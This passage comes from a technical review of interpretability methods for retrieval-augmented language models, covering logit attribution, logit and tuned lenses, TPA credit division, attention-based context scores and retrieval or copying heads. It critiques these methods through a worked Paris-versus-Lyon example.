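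That figure is probably too pessimistic for conflict prompts. Baroni and colleagues measured the logit of a single token. A change of scale multiplies the whole of that logit, including any part that all tokens share, whereas a logit difference cancels the shared part. Chlenski and colleagues worked with differences. They deleted sentences from prompts and divided the resulting change in the log-odds into a part due to the changed vector and a part due to the changed scale:

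$$\Delta z = \frac{\Delta h}{s(h)} + h'\,\frac{s(h') - s(h)}{s(h)\,s(h')}$$

Here $h$ and $h'$ are the final vectors before normalisation with and without the sentence, $\Delta h$ is $h - h'$, and $\Delta z$ is the difference after normalisation. The formula leaves out the learned constants. They found that the second term had only a small effect on the log-odds. Deleting a sentence differs from deleting a component, so this result suggests but does not prove that the second term is also small for components. A researcher can check any particular case with little computation by subtracting the component and recomputing $s$.

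Another approach is to remove the normalisation. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, did this for GPT-2 Small with 500 million tokens of further training. Baroni and colleagues extended the procedure to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the varying scale in one normalisation layer with a constant equal to its average value, trained the model briefly to let it adapt, and moved on to the next layer. Removing all the normalisation at once destroyed the model's performance, but removing it gradually raised the prediction loss by between 0.03 and 0.10 on their filtered test set, compared with the best version that kept normalisation. In the resulting GPT-2 Small, direct logit attribution had zero error, as it must when the scale is constant.

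The altered models also reveal an effect that freezing the scale hides, which is that an FFN can influence the prediction by changing the scale. Some neurons in GPT-2's last FFN write large vectors that change all logits by about the same amount. They contribute almost nothing directly to any logit difference, but they regulate the model's confidence through the scale. When Baroni and colleagues fixed three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium at their average activations, predictions got worse in the original model and stayed the same in the model without normalisation. An FFN that enlarges $s$ pulls $d$ toward zero whichever city has the higher logit. This makes the model less certain without adding any fact about the company. A researcher who removed the FFN and saw the answer change could mistake this effect for stored knowledge.

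Removing normalisation still changes the model. The altered versions of GPT-2 were noticeably overconfident, and the largest one failed badly on a few unusual sequences. The experiments also did not go beyond GPT-2, which is much smaller than the Llama models used in most RAG research. For Llama models, the practical choice is to freeze the scale and check the contributions that matter most.

### Crediting components with changes in probability

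Users care more about probabilities than logits, and several researchers have tried to divide the probability itself. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025) propose one such method, *TPA* (next token probability attribution), as a basis for detecting unsupported answers. It computes a probability from the residual stream after every block and credits that block with the change.

The reading multiplies the current vector $h$ by the output matrix $W_U$ and applies softmax, without any normalisation:

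$$\Phi(h, y) = \left[\text{softmax}(h W_U)\right]_y$$

where $y$ is the token that the model went on to generate. With $x^{\text{mid},l}$ for the stream between the attention block and the FFN of layer $l$, the credits are

$$\Delta P_{\text{att}}^{l} = \Phi(x^{\text{mid},l}, y) - \Phi(x^{l-1}, y), \qquad \Delta P_{\text{ffn}}^{l} = \Phi(x^{l}, y) - \Phi(x^{\text{mid},l}, y)$$

The embedding gets a credit of $\Phi(x^0, y)$, and the final normalisation gets the difference between the model's actual output and the last reading, $P_{\text{final}}(y) - \Phi(x^L, y)$. The central theorem in *TPA* is that these credits add up exactly to the final probability.

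In the example, with only two candidates and all the learned constants equal to 1, the credits for "Lyon" are as follows.

| After this component | Running raw total | Probability read from the stream | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.2 | 0.550 | 0.550 |
| Attention-1 | 0.8 | 0.690 | +0.140 |
| FFN-1 | 0.4 | 0.599 | -0.091 |
| Attention-2 | 3.4 | 0.968 | +0.369 |
| FFN-2 | 1.6 | 0.832 | -0.136 |
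| Final normalisation | 0.8 | 0.690 | -0.142 |

The embedding receives a large share of the credit because the simplification to two candidates gives "Lyon" a probability of 0.5 before any evidence. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so an empty vector would give each one a probability close to zero.

The credits do add up to 0.690, but the proof shows how little this implies. Every intermediate reading appears twice, once with a plus sign as the end of one step and once with a minus sign as the start of the next:

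$$\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(\Phi(x^{l},y) - \Phi(x^{l-1},y)\right) = \Phi(x^{L},y) - \Phi(x^{0},y)$$

In this telescoping sum, everything between the endpoints cancels, and it would do so whatever $\Phi$ measured. Suppose a fault made the reading after attention-1 come out as 0.10 instead of 0.690. Attention-1 would then get -0.450 and FFN-1 would get +0.499, and the total would still be 0.690. The theorem guarantees that the credits account for all of the probability, but it provides no evidence that any individual credit is right.

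The credit for the final normalisation illustrates the problem. Dividing every vector by the final scale of 2 before reading it changes the credits to 0.525 for the embedding, +0.074 and -0.049 for the first layer, +0.296 and -0.156 for the second, and zero for the normalisation. These also add up to 0.690. The model and prompt are the same, but in the original division normalisation counted most against "Lyon", slightly more than FFN-2.

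A more troubling problem is that two models with identical predictions can get very different credits. Each block normalises its input, so the overall length of the vector makes no difference to it. Imagine a copy of the model in which the embedding and everything the blocks write are five times larger. The final scale is then 10 instead of 2, and the copy gives the same predictions as the original for every prompt. But the running totals are now 1, 4, 2, 17 and 8. FFN-2 gets almost exactly zero credit, because the readings before and after it are both above 0.999, while the final normalisation gets -0.310. Direct logit attribution gives the same answer for both models, since the raw contributions and the final scale are both five times larger in the copy.

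Normalisation credits from *TPA* are therefore hard to compare across models. Lu and colleagues found that a large normalisation credit on numerals pointed to an unsupported answer in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 but a supported one in the 13-billion version. They suggest that larger models may use normalisation differently. Differences in typical vector length could also contribute.

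*IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026) avoids this problem by normalising each vector before reading it. The method starts from the average vector over the sequence and integrates the gradient of the probability along a path through the layers. Such an integral always equals the difference between its endpoints, so each layer's credit is again the change in the reading, and the credits again add up exactly. Nguyen presents this as the first exact division of probability across layers, although *TPA* came earlier.

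*IG-Lens* acknowledges that a layer's credit leaves out its influence on later layers, because the method's reading includes none of them. Nguyen describes the credit as the additional probability readable from the stream at a given layer compared with the previous chosen one. The values therefore also depend on which layers the researcher chooses. In one example, a small Llama model answers a question about the capital of Vietnam, and the table of results begins at layer 12, so that layer's credit of 0.96 for the word "capital" covers the work of the first twelve layers together. Nguyen proposes to test the method by disabling the layers with the highest credits, which should lower the probability more than disabling others, but reports no results.

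### Why the order matters

Direct contributions to a logit difference do not depend on the order of counting. Attention-2 multiplies the odds of "Lyon" against "Paris" by $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5, and FFN-2 multiplies them by $e^{-0.9}$, or about 0.41, whichever is counted first. The change in probability credited to each varies with the order, because the curve from logits to probabilities is steep in the middle and flat at the ends.

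When TPA reaches FFN-2, attention-2 has already raised the probability of "Lyon" to 0.968. The probability curve is nearly flat there, so when FFN-2 adds -1.8 to the running total, the probability falls by only 0.136. If FFN-2 were counted before attention-2, with both outputs unchanged, the total would go from 0.4 to -1.4 and the probability from 0.599 to 0.198. FFN-2's credit would be -0.401, about three times as large. Attention-2 would then raise the total to 1.6 and get +0.634 instead of +0.369.

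The usual order matches the order in which the model computes, since FFN-2's input included attention-2's output, but running later is no reason for a component to contribute less to the prediction. Some models, such as GPT-NeoX-20B, compute both blocks of a layer in parallel from the same input, so neither comes first.

The distortion also tends to favor attention, because attention always goes first within each layer of a standard model. Suppose that FFN-2 had agreed with attention-2 and contributed +1.8 toward "Lyon", as it might if the model had learned about the move. Attention-2 would still get +0.369, but FFN-2 would get only +0.027, because the probability would already be 0.968 and could hardly rise further. In the opposite order, FFN-2 would get +0.302 and attention-2 +0.094. When the passage and the weights agree, which is the more common situation in practice, TPA could therefore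 attribute an answer almost entirely to attention even though both blocks contributed strongly to it.

Averaging over all possible orders would remove the dependence on order. Game theorists call the result a Shapley value. In the original example, averaging over just the two orders above gives attention-2 +0.502 and FFN-2 -0.268. But a 32-layer model has 64 blocks and far too many orders to try them all, so one has to sample them, and most of the intermediate vectors would be ones the model never produced. Staying with logits seems simpler. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), which describes another method for dividing credit among components, stops at the logits partly because the softmax curve is flat at its ends. When a model is very confident, the gradient of its softmax nearly vanishes, so a gradient-based method has little credit to distribute.

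The heads within one attention block work in parallel, so TPA cannot credit them one after another. It calculates each head's contribution $\Delta z_h$ to the logit of the generated token and divides the block's credit among the heads in proportion to $e^{\Delta z_h}$. It then divides each head's share among the tokens that the head attended to. Lu and colleagues chose exponentials because dividing in proportion to the contributions themselves becomes unstable when they sum to nearly zero.

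Exponentials are always positive, though, so a head can be blamed for a drop in probability that it opposed. Suppose a block has two heads contributing +1 and -2 to a token's logit, and the block lowers the token's probability by 0.10. The head that supported the token gets 95% of the blame because its exponential is larger. The method also spreads credit widely. If one head out of 32 adds 1 to the logit and the rest add nothing, that head gets 8% of the block's credit and each of the others gets 3%. The heads' shares still add up exactly to the block's total. A detector that learns from many examples may still find useful patterns in these numbers, but they are a poor guide to which head caused the change.

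### Reading a prediction from an unfinished state

Whether the credits mean anything depends on the intermediate readings. They are a version of the logit lens, a technique that an interpretability researcher writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. The usual form includes the final normalisation:

$$\text{LogitLens}(x^l) = \text{norm}(x^l)\, W_U$$

The logit lens treats the vector after layer $l$ as if it were the final one. As Chlenski and colleagues explain, it reads partial sums of the residual stream, renormalised each time, while direct logit attribution reads the individual terms of the complete sum.

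When the lens works, it shows how a prediction develops from layer to layer. It worked reasonably well on GPT-2, but Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that it failed on several later models. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top prediction was often the token the model had just read.

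The lens is also systematically biased. Averaged over many positions in a text, it should give each token about the same probability as the model's final output does. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. For comparison, the final outputs of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differed by 0.0068 bits on the same measure. If the lens ranks "Paris" above "Lyon" at an early layer, that may reflect the model's stored knowledge, or the lens may rank "Paris" higher at that layer whatever the prompt.

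One reason for the bias is that layers represent information differently. Belrose and colleagues compared how the entries of the residual stream vary together at different layers and found that the patterns differ more the farther apart the layers are. The output matrix is suited to the final layer, so applying it to earlier ones may give inaccurate results. The lens also leaves out what later layers would have added, including anything they add for almost every prompt, which the model may have come to rely on.

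More recent work has not shown the early readings to be reliable. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that most of the logit lens's top predictions in early layers were tokens outside the thousand most frequent. The most likely explanation it offers is that this group contains tens of thousands of tokens, so a lens that cannot decode the vector will usually output one of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, notes that on some tasks that involve continuing a pattern from the prompt, the lens may show no clear prediction until the last few layers. The same could happen with "Lyon", in which case its late appearance in the lens would be weak evidence that the information reached the last position late.

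Comparing prompts can remove some of the bias. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) tested lenses on a language model connected to images, checking whether "dog" scored above "cat" on parts of a picture. Under the logit lens, "dog" scored higher until about layer 45, even on pictures that contained only cats. The researchers subtracted how often "dog" scored higher on cats from how often it did so on dogs. After this correction, the lens was weak and unstable before about layer 50. For the conflict prompt, one can similarly read the logit difference between "Lyon" and "Paris" at every layer in the conflicting and agreeing versions, then subtract one from the other. A preference for "Paris" that comes from the lens alone should largely cancel, though the subtraction cannot recover information that the lens cannot read.

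### The tuned lens and its successors

Belrose and colleagues proposed a trained correction. Their tuned lens applies a learned matrix $A_l$ and a learned vector $b_l$ to the stream after layer $l$ and then reads the result with the ordinary logit lens:

$$\text{TunedLens}_l(x^l) = \text{LogitLens}(A_l x^l + b_l)$$

They kept the language model fixed and trained each pair $(A_l, b_l)$ to make the reading match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted the next token better in every model family they tried. They also identified the directions in the stream that most influenced the lens and removed them from the model. These directions tended to have an unusually large influence on the model's own output, which suggests that the lens and the model rely on similar information.

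The lens is trained to predict the model's final output, which makes it hard to tell when an answer emerged. If an early vector shows only that the question concerns a French company, and the model usually answers such questions with "Paris", the lens can learn to output "Paris" before the model has retrieved anything. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports a similar criticism, that the tuned lens tends to skip to the final answer on prompts that require an unspoken intermediate step. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* found that frequent tokens dominate the lens's predictions at early layers. The paper checked whether training had introduced this pattern and concluded that it reflects information in those layers, so the sources disagree somewhat about how far to trust the lens there.

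The tuned lens is also awkward for dividing credit. Each layer has its own matrix, so the reading can change between two layers even if the stream does not. A layer that wrote nothing would then receive credit for the change of matrix. The credits would still add up exactly, for the same reason as before.

The criticism of the tuned lens came from the developers of a newer alternative, the Jacobian lens. Anthropic researchers introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Instead of training a matrix to match the final prediction, they calculate how a small change in the stream at layer $l$ would affect the final vector at the same and later positions, and average this over a thousand prompts:

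$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x^{L}_{t'}}{\partial x^{l}_{t}}\right], \quad t' \ge t, \qquad \text{JLens}(x^l) = \text{softmax}\left(\text{norm}(J_l x^l)\, W_U\right)$$

Here $t$ and $t'$ are token positions. Setting $J_l$ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens. The Jacobian lens takes later layers into account, but only through their average effect, and even its readings are noisy and largely uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the model. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) attributes the Jacobian lens's biases largely to approximating a nonlinear function with a linear one.

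The newer lens also differs from the next-token prediction because it averages over what the model might output later. A high score for "Paris" in a middle layer could mean that the model represents the city without being about to output it. Such scores may help find an answer from memory that the model suppressed, but they cannot be added up to give the probability of "Lyon". The newer lens is also not always better. In the image experiments of *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, it distinguished dogs from cats starting at the first layer in one model, but the plain logit lens gave the stronger signal in the late layers of three Qwen models.

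The drift between layers also affects direct logit attribution, even though that method needs no intermediate predictions. Suppose FFN-1 retrieves "Paris" from the weights but writes it in a form that overlaps little with the output direction $v$, and attention-2 or FFN-2 later converts it into that direction. The method then assigns FFN-1 a direct contribution close to zero and attributes the prediction to the component that did the conversion. A small direct contribution from an early layer is therefore poor evidence that the layer supplied no knowledge.

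## Measuring what attention takes from the retrieved passages

In the worked example, attention-2 contributed +3.0 toward "Lyon" before normalisation. That figure covers everything the block copied to the last position, including material from the question, so it does not show how much came from the passage. To find out, a researcher has to look at where each head attended and what it copied from there.

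The simplest measure is the total attention weight on the passage. If $C$ is the set of positions that the passage occupies and $i$ is the last position of the prompt, the total for one head is

$$A_C^{l,h} = \sum_{j \in C} a_{i,j}^{l,h}$$

Attention weights are easy to extract from any open model, and they add up to one over the whole prompt. But a passage's share of them depends heavily on its length, so it can't be read as a percentage of influence. A head that spread its attention evenly over a 500-token prompt would put 80% of it on a 400-token passage without having selected anything. Averaging over heads adds another distortion, because a head with almost no output counts as much as one that determines the answer.

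A large attention weight on relevant text doesn't prove that the text contributes usefully. Yu and Ha (2026), in *Warranted Attention*, point out that a passage can resemble a question without supporting its answer. They trained an evidence-selection model to multiply each attended passage by a learned factor between 0.05 and 1. The factor averaged 0.89 for passages that supported the answer and about 0.5 for distracting ones. But the model's score for ranking evidence rose only from 0.911 to 0.914, where 1 is perfect, so the distractors had probably done little harm in that model.

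### From attention weight to contribution

A better measure includes what the head copies. The contribution of position $j$ toward "Lyon" over "Paris" is

$$c_j = a_{i,j}\,(x_j W_{OV}) \cdot v$$

where $v$ is the direction that separates the two cities' logits and $x_j$ is the normalised vector that entered the layer at position $j$. Summed over all positions, these contributions equal the head's total exactly. The calculation is also cheap, since $(x_j W_{OV}) \cdot v$ equals $x_j \cdot (W_{OV} v)$, and the vector $W_{OV} v$ is the same at every position.

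Suppose for simplicity that attention-2 has only one head, and that its +3.0 divides as follows.

| Source | Attention weight | Contribution per unit of weight | Raw contribution toward "Lyon" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage | 0.25 | 10 | 2.50 |
| Question | 0.15 | 3 | 0.45 |
| First token | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 3.00 |

The passage receives 25% of the attention weight but accounts for 83% of the block's contribution to the logit difference, or 1.25 out of 1.5 after division by the final scale of 2. Someone who looked only at the weights would wrongly conclude that the head mostly ignored the passage.

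*Attention is Not Only a Weight* introduced a measure of this kind in 2020, using the length of the weighted vector, $\lVert a_{i,j}\, x_j W_{OV} \rVert$, instead of its projection on an output direction. The paper argues that analyzing weights alone neglects the effect of the transformed vector. In an illustration from *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021), a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 adds a vector of length 2 to the sum, twice as long as the one added by a weight of 1.0 on a vector of length 1.

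The length of the vector measures how much a position wrote, regardless of content. This is too coarse for the conflict prompt, because a long vector may favour "Paris" or may carry only the information that the next word is a place name. Projecting the vector on $v$ shows which city it favours, but discards everything that does not bear on these two cities. The projection also counts only direct effects, like the division among layers from which it derives.

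### The first token as an attention sink

The 0.60 on the first token is realistic. Many heads put much of their attention on the opening token of the prompt, which is often a marker with no meaning. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. In *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025) give sinks as one reason to distrust attention weights, because sinks obscure the weights on other tokens.

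A sink on the first token cannot pass on anything from the passage, because each position in a decoder-only model receives information only from itself and earlier positions. At any given layer, its vector is therefore the same in every prompt that begins with that token. But the sink can take up weight that would otherwise go to other tokens, which reduces their contribution to the head's output. If the head in the example put 0.20 on the first token and divided the rest in the same proportions as before, the weights on the passage and the question would double, and the passage would contribute 5.0.

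This matters for the interpretation of a score that Dassen and colleagues use to detect false citations. Their beginning-of-sentence attention score is simply the weight on the first token:

$$\text{BAS}^{l,h} = a_{i,1}^{l,h}$$

They measure the score at the digit that identifies the cited document, and it would be 0.60 for the head in the example. They found higher scores at correct citations than at false ones. They suggest that the model uses the sink to synthesise retrieved information before it writes a citation. The datasets were fairly small, with 208 correct and 93 false citations from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and 465 correct and 107 false from an 8-billion-parameter one.

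"Synthesis" seems to overstate what happens when a head attends to a token that contains no retrieved information. The research that Dassen and colleagues cite for it describes how a sink keeps token representations from collapsing into one another over a long context, which fits the volume-control reading better. A correct citation may need only a few heads to copy something while the others are kept quiet. The score could still be a useful signal, but it doesn't measure how much the model took from the passage.

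It is also unclear whether attention to an opening token is generally a good sign. *AttnComp* (2025), a method for shortening retrieved text before the model answers, reports that attention to the first token of the context increases as the context as a whole becomes less relevant. The two findings do not contradict each other, because the measurement served a different purpose and, if something precedes the passage, this token is not the first one in the prompt. But a researcher who sums attention over the passage would include this token, so the total could rise because the passage is useless.

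A common-sense fix is to leave out the sink and rescale the remaining weights. In the example, this raises the passage's share from 25% to 0.25/0.40, or 62.5%. That is still well below 83%, because the rescaled weights do not account for what the head copies.

### Scores that measure similarity

Sun and colleagues' External Context Score measures how closely the response resembles the parts of the passage that a head attended to. It uses neither weights nor contributions. They calculate it as follows for one head and one token of the response.

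1. Take the head's attention weights from the current position to the tokens of the retrieved passage, and keep the 10% of tokens with the largest weights.
2. Average the final-layer vectors at those positions.
3. Compute the cosine between this average and the final-layer vector at the current position.

In symbols, with $\mathcal{I}^{l,h}$ for the set of selected tokens,

$$e = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}^{l,h}|} \sum_{j \in \mathcal{I}^{l,h}} x_j^L, \qquad \text{ECS}_i^{l,h} = \frac{e \cdot x_i^L}{\lVert e \rVert\, \lVert x_i^L \rVert}$$

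The score for the whole response is the average over its tokens. A high score should mean both that the head attended to the right text and that the model kept the information until the end.

The calculation uses the head only to select tokens in the first step and does not use the head's output. All heads in a run share the same final-layer vectors. Two heads that select the same tokens therefore get identical scores, even if one puts 25% of its attention on the passage and the other 0.25%, or one raises the logit of "Lyon" and the other lowers it.

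The final-layer vectors are also an odd choice for representing what a token means, because the model uses them to predict the next token. The final vector at "Lyon" in the passage mostly carries information about the word that follows. A head that attends to the right word may therefore select a vector that has little to do with the city, although averaging over many tokens probably weakens this effect.

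Sun and colleagues used this score to compare supported and unsupported responses by Llama 2 7B in the RAGTruth training data. For 1,006 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, the average score was higher for the supported responses. They conclude that the model uses the passage less when it produces an unsupported answer.

It is hard to believe that 98% of the heads in a model specialise in using retrieved text, when most studies find that only a few do much of it. A simpler explanation is that the heads' scores are all computed from the same final-layer vectors. If supported responses stay closer to the wording of the passage, their final vectors will resemble those of the passage more, and nearly all the scores will rise together, whichever tokens each head selected. The result would then mainly be evidence that unsupported responses resemble the passage less, and would tell us little about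 individual heads.

Similarity also cannot distinguish copying from agreement, since a "Paris" recalled from the weights resembles the passage as much as a copied one.

A low score could mean that the heads attended to the wrong text or that the model lost the information afterwards. Sun and colleagues tried to tell which, using responses with known errors. They divided each retrieved document into short spans and found the span that received the highest average attention while the model was writing the unsupported text. GPT-4o then judged whether that span was enough to reveal the conflict. It was in 77.5% of cases, so Sun and colleagues infer that the model usually attends to the right text but then loses the information.

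The experiment doesn't fully support that inference. It included no comparison with randomly chosen spans, which might often pass in a short document. The judge also received the annotators' explanation of the error, which could make a loosely related span look relevant. Even if attention did reach the right text, the heads may never have written the useful part into the residual stream, in which case later layers could not have lost it. Projecting the heads' outputs onto the correct and incorrect answers would help distinguish these cases.

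A variant of the score matches each longer piece of the response with the piece of the passage that receives the most attention from it. It then compares the two using a separate embedding model, a network that converts text into vectors for search. The examined model only determines which pieces are compared. The variant may well help detect errors, but it is even further from measuring what attention transmitted.

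In its published formula, the External Context Score selects its tokens only from the attention weights on the retrieved text. In the notation of Sun and colleagues, the question occupies positions 1 to $q$ and the retrieved text positions $q+1$ to $c$, so a sink at the start of the prompt is outside the range. Dassen and colleagues criticise the score for considering the entire prompt, so that instructions, the question and the attention sink dilute the signal, but the formula does not support this criticism.

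The alternative that Dassen and colleagues propose, the contextual alignment score, does differ in how it treats the passage. It includes all the passage tokens and weights each one by the attention it received:

$$\text{CAS}^{l,h} = \cos\left(\sum_{j \in C} a_{i,j}^{l,h}\, x_j^L,\; x_i^L\right)$$

Suppose the passage has 200 tokens, and a head puts 0.20 of its attention on "Lyon" and spreads 0.05 over the other 199. The External Context Score selects 20 tokens and counts them equally, so "Lyon" makes up 5% of the average. In the contextual alignment score it makes up 80%, which seems a clear improvement for a head that focuses on a single word.

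The formula still uses final-layer vectors and leaves out $W_{OV}$, so it does not measure what the head copied. It also does not measure how much attention the head paid to the passage overall. A cosine does not depend on the lengths of the vectors, so dividing every weight in the sum by 100 leaves the score unchanged.

### Dividing a block's credit among sources

TPA, Lu and colleagues' method for crediting each block with a change in probability, also divides the attention block's credit among the question, the retrieved passage, the earlier tokens of the response and the current token. It first splits the credit among the heads using the softmax described in the previous section, then splits each head's share among the tokens in proportion to attention weight.

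The softmax gives some of the credit for an increase even to a head that opposed it. If attention-2 had two heads that contributed +3.0 and -1.0 to the logit of "Lyon", the second head would get $e^{-1}/(e^{3} + e^{-1})$, or 1.8%, of the credit.

The division among tokens distorts the result more in this example. With a single head, TPA's credit for attention-2 was +0.369. The passage has a quarter of the attention weight, so it gets 0.092. The remaining 0.277 goes to the question, because Lu and colleagues define the question as running from the first position of the prompt to the start of the retrieved text, which includes the sink. Splitting the same credit in proportion to contribution would give the passage 0.308 and everything else 0.062.

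| Source | Share by attention weight, as in TPA | Share by contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Passage | 0.092 | 0.308 |
| Question and first token | 0.277 | 0.062 |

In a prompt with a strong sink, TPA can thus credit the question for an answer that the head copied from the passage. A simple fix would be to replace the attention weights with each token's contribution to the logit, since TPA already calculates each head's contribution, which is a sum over tokens. The method would then have to handle negative terms, which is perhaps why Lu and colleagues avoided this approach.

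### Copying heads

Many studies first identify the heads that specialise in copying text from the prompt to the output, and then measure only those.

One approach examines a head's weights without running the model. Elhage and colleagues multiplied the embedding matrix, the head's own matrix and the output matrix:

$$M = W_E W_{OV} W_U$$

The entry of $M$ in the row for "Lyon" and the column for "Paris" is the amount by which attending to "Lyon" raises the logit of "Paris". Each diagonal entry is the amount by which attending to a token raises that token's own logit. A head whose matrix has mostly positive eigenvalues is a copying head. A positive eigenvalue means that attending to some combination of tokens raises the logits of that same combination. This eigenvalue test treats the attended vector as a bare token embedding, which is most plausible in early layers, because in later layers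 the vector at "Lyon" also contains much other information.

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, $M$ has about a billion entries, so Sun and colleagues use an approximation. They rank the heads by the absolute value of the trace, which is the sum of the diagonal entries and equals the sum of the eigenvalues. They combine this ranking with one derived from the Gershgorin circle theorem, which confines each eigenvalue to a disc around one of the diagonal entries.

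Taking the absolute value would rank a head with a large negative trace near the top, even though such a head lowers the logits of the tokens it attends to, which is the opposite of copying. This matters in practice because Sun and colleagues themselves suggest that copy-suppressing heads may explain why the model loses information from the passage. The discs may not help much either, because the radius of each one is the sum of the absolute values of all the other entries in its row. With tens of thousands of entries, that sum could easily be too large for the disc to reveal much about the sign of an eigenvalue.

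Across the heads of Llama 2 7B, the copying score correlated at 0.41 with the gap in External Context Score between supported and unsupported responses. This moderate correlation accounts for about a sixth of the variation. Sun and colleagues also disturbed the attention of the top copying heads, which had a larger effect than disturbing other heads. This is better evidence than the correlation that these heads matter.

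### Retrieval heads

The other common approach is to observe attention heads as the model writes. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) introduced a test that hides a sentence in a long irrelevant text and asks a question whose answer is that sentence. As the model repeats the sentence, the test checks whether each head is attending to the token the model is writing. If so, the head counts as copying that token. A head's retrieval score is the fraction of the hidden sentence's tokens that it copies. If the sentence has 20 tokens and a head attends to the right one for 8 of them, its score is 0.4.

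Few heads do this often. Depending on the model, 45% to 73% of heads had a score of zero, and only about 3% to 6% scored above 0.1. *DySCO* (2026), which presents a method for adjusting attention in long prompts, still describes retrieval heads as less than 5% of the total.

The test rewards literal repetition, and *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) argues that it may therefore miss heads that support paraphrase or reasoning over the text. If the passage says that a company "has relocated to France's third-largest city" and the model answers "Lyon", no head can attend to "Lyon" in the passage, so every head scores zero on that token. The paper instead selects heads by how much attention goes from the question to the relevant text. *HeadMem* uses a version of this criterion, averaging the attention from each question token to the answer's location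 and keeping the 16 heads with the highest averages.

Masking those 16 heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered its long-context score from 82.5 to 54.4. Masking more heads had a larger effect. With the top 64 masked, the score fell to 7.1, compared with a median of 48.2 for random sets of 64 heads from the same layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, masking that model's own top 16 lowered the score from 71.5 to 44.1, compared with a median of 64.2 for random sets. The models depend on these heads to find text in long prompts, but may depend on them less when the prompt contains one short passage.

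These heads work largely by matching words and miss evidence that shares no token with the question. In the Llama model's selected heads, a question token that also appeared in the context put an average of 9.0% of its attention on the tokens just after the matching word, compared with 0.4% in the other heads. The heads missed evidence most clearly in tasks where the evidence forms a chain. They found the first statement, which contained a value from the question, but the text they selected never included all five statements of a chain. A similar failure could occur in RAG if one sentence says that the company has merged with another firm, and a later sentence places that firm in Lyon without mentioning the company.

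However, *HeadMem* also reports results on NoLiMa, a benchmark in which the question and the evidence are connected by meaning but share no words. With contexts of about 8,000 tokens, the text selected by these heads led to a score of 34.8, compared with 9.0 for a keyword search and 31.7 for the model with the full text. The heads must therefore respond to some associations beyond identical tokens. Overall, they seem to match words best, manage some simple associations, and fail when the second piece of evidence makes sense only after the first.

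Different criteria select different heads, often in different layers. *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (2025) identified "contextual heads", which control how the model's attention is distributed over the context. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, only 5 of the top 20 contextual heads were also among the top 20 retrieval heads. Contextual heads were mainly in the middle and late layers, and *AttnComp* found that middle-layer heads were best at singling out relevant evidence, whereas the two highest-ranked heads in *HeadMem* were both in layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B. Heads that match the question's words can appear in early layers, while a method that measures effects on the output tends to favour late heads. A claim that "retrieval happens in the upper layers" therefore means little unless it specifies the selection criterion. Heads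 chosen on one dataset may also behave differently on another.

### Heads that supply stored knowledge

The criteria above look only for heads that use the context. Kahardipraja and colleagues also looked for heads that do the opposite. They applied a method called layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the logit of the answer and works backwards, dividing each component's relevance among its inputs until it reaches the prompt. For each head they added up the positive relevance of its output, $R_h$, over all positions. They did this for prompts with an altered passage, where the model gave the altered answer, and for questions without a passage, where it gave the correct one. The difference between the averages is

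$$D_h = \mathbb{E}_{\text{altered passage}}\left[R_h\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{no passage}}\left[R_h\right]$$

They called the 100 heads with the highest values in-context heads and the 100 with the lowest values parametric heads. Each group made up roughly 10% to 15% of the heads in the three models they tested, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

Removing the in-context heads mostly harmed answers to questions with a passage, while removing the parametric heads mostly harmed answers to questions without one. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing 20 heads from the relevant group reduced performance by 14% to 64%, depending on the setting, while removing random heads had little effect. Removing heads chosen on one set of questions had similar effects on another set. Removing 20 in-context heads did about as much damage as removing 100 heads chosen by their attention weights, so measuring a head's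 contribution appears to be a much more efficient way to find the important ones.

The parametric heads are a serious problem for the working hypothesis that attention supplies information from the passage and FFNs supply stored knowledge. The experiment does not show whether these heads store facts in their own weights or carry facts from an earlier FFN's output. Either way, a measure that credits all of attention's output to the passage would be wrong for them. The fixed group size limits what one can conclude about the number of parametric heads, because the ranking always selects 100, however weak the last of them is.

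Presentation slides for *The Atlas of In-Context Learning* report that the activity of retrieval heads reliably shows whether a prediction comes from the context or from memory, and that it can also be used to locate the answer in the text. Kahardipraja and colleagues describe these results as preliminary.

### Indirect routes from the passage

Splitting a head's contribution by position can also misattribute information, because by the second layer attention has already moved information between positions. If the passage comes before the question, attention-1 may have copied "Lyon" from the passage to the position of "office" in the question. When attention-2 later takes "Lyon" from there, the split attributes it to the question.

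In the example, the question contributed 0.45. If all of that originally came from the passage, the passage's true share of attention-2's output would be 2.95 out of 3.0, or 98% instead of 83%. The order of the prompt limits how large this effect can be. If the question comes first, its tokens cannot take in information from the passage, but an instruction after the passage still can, and so can the response itself in a long answer. Once the model has written "Lyon", it can later copy the name from its own text, and TPA would attribute the name to the earlier response even though it came from the passage.

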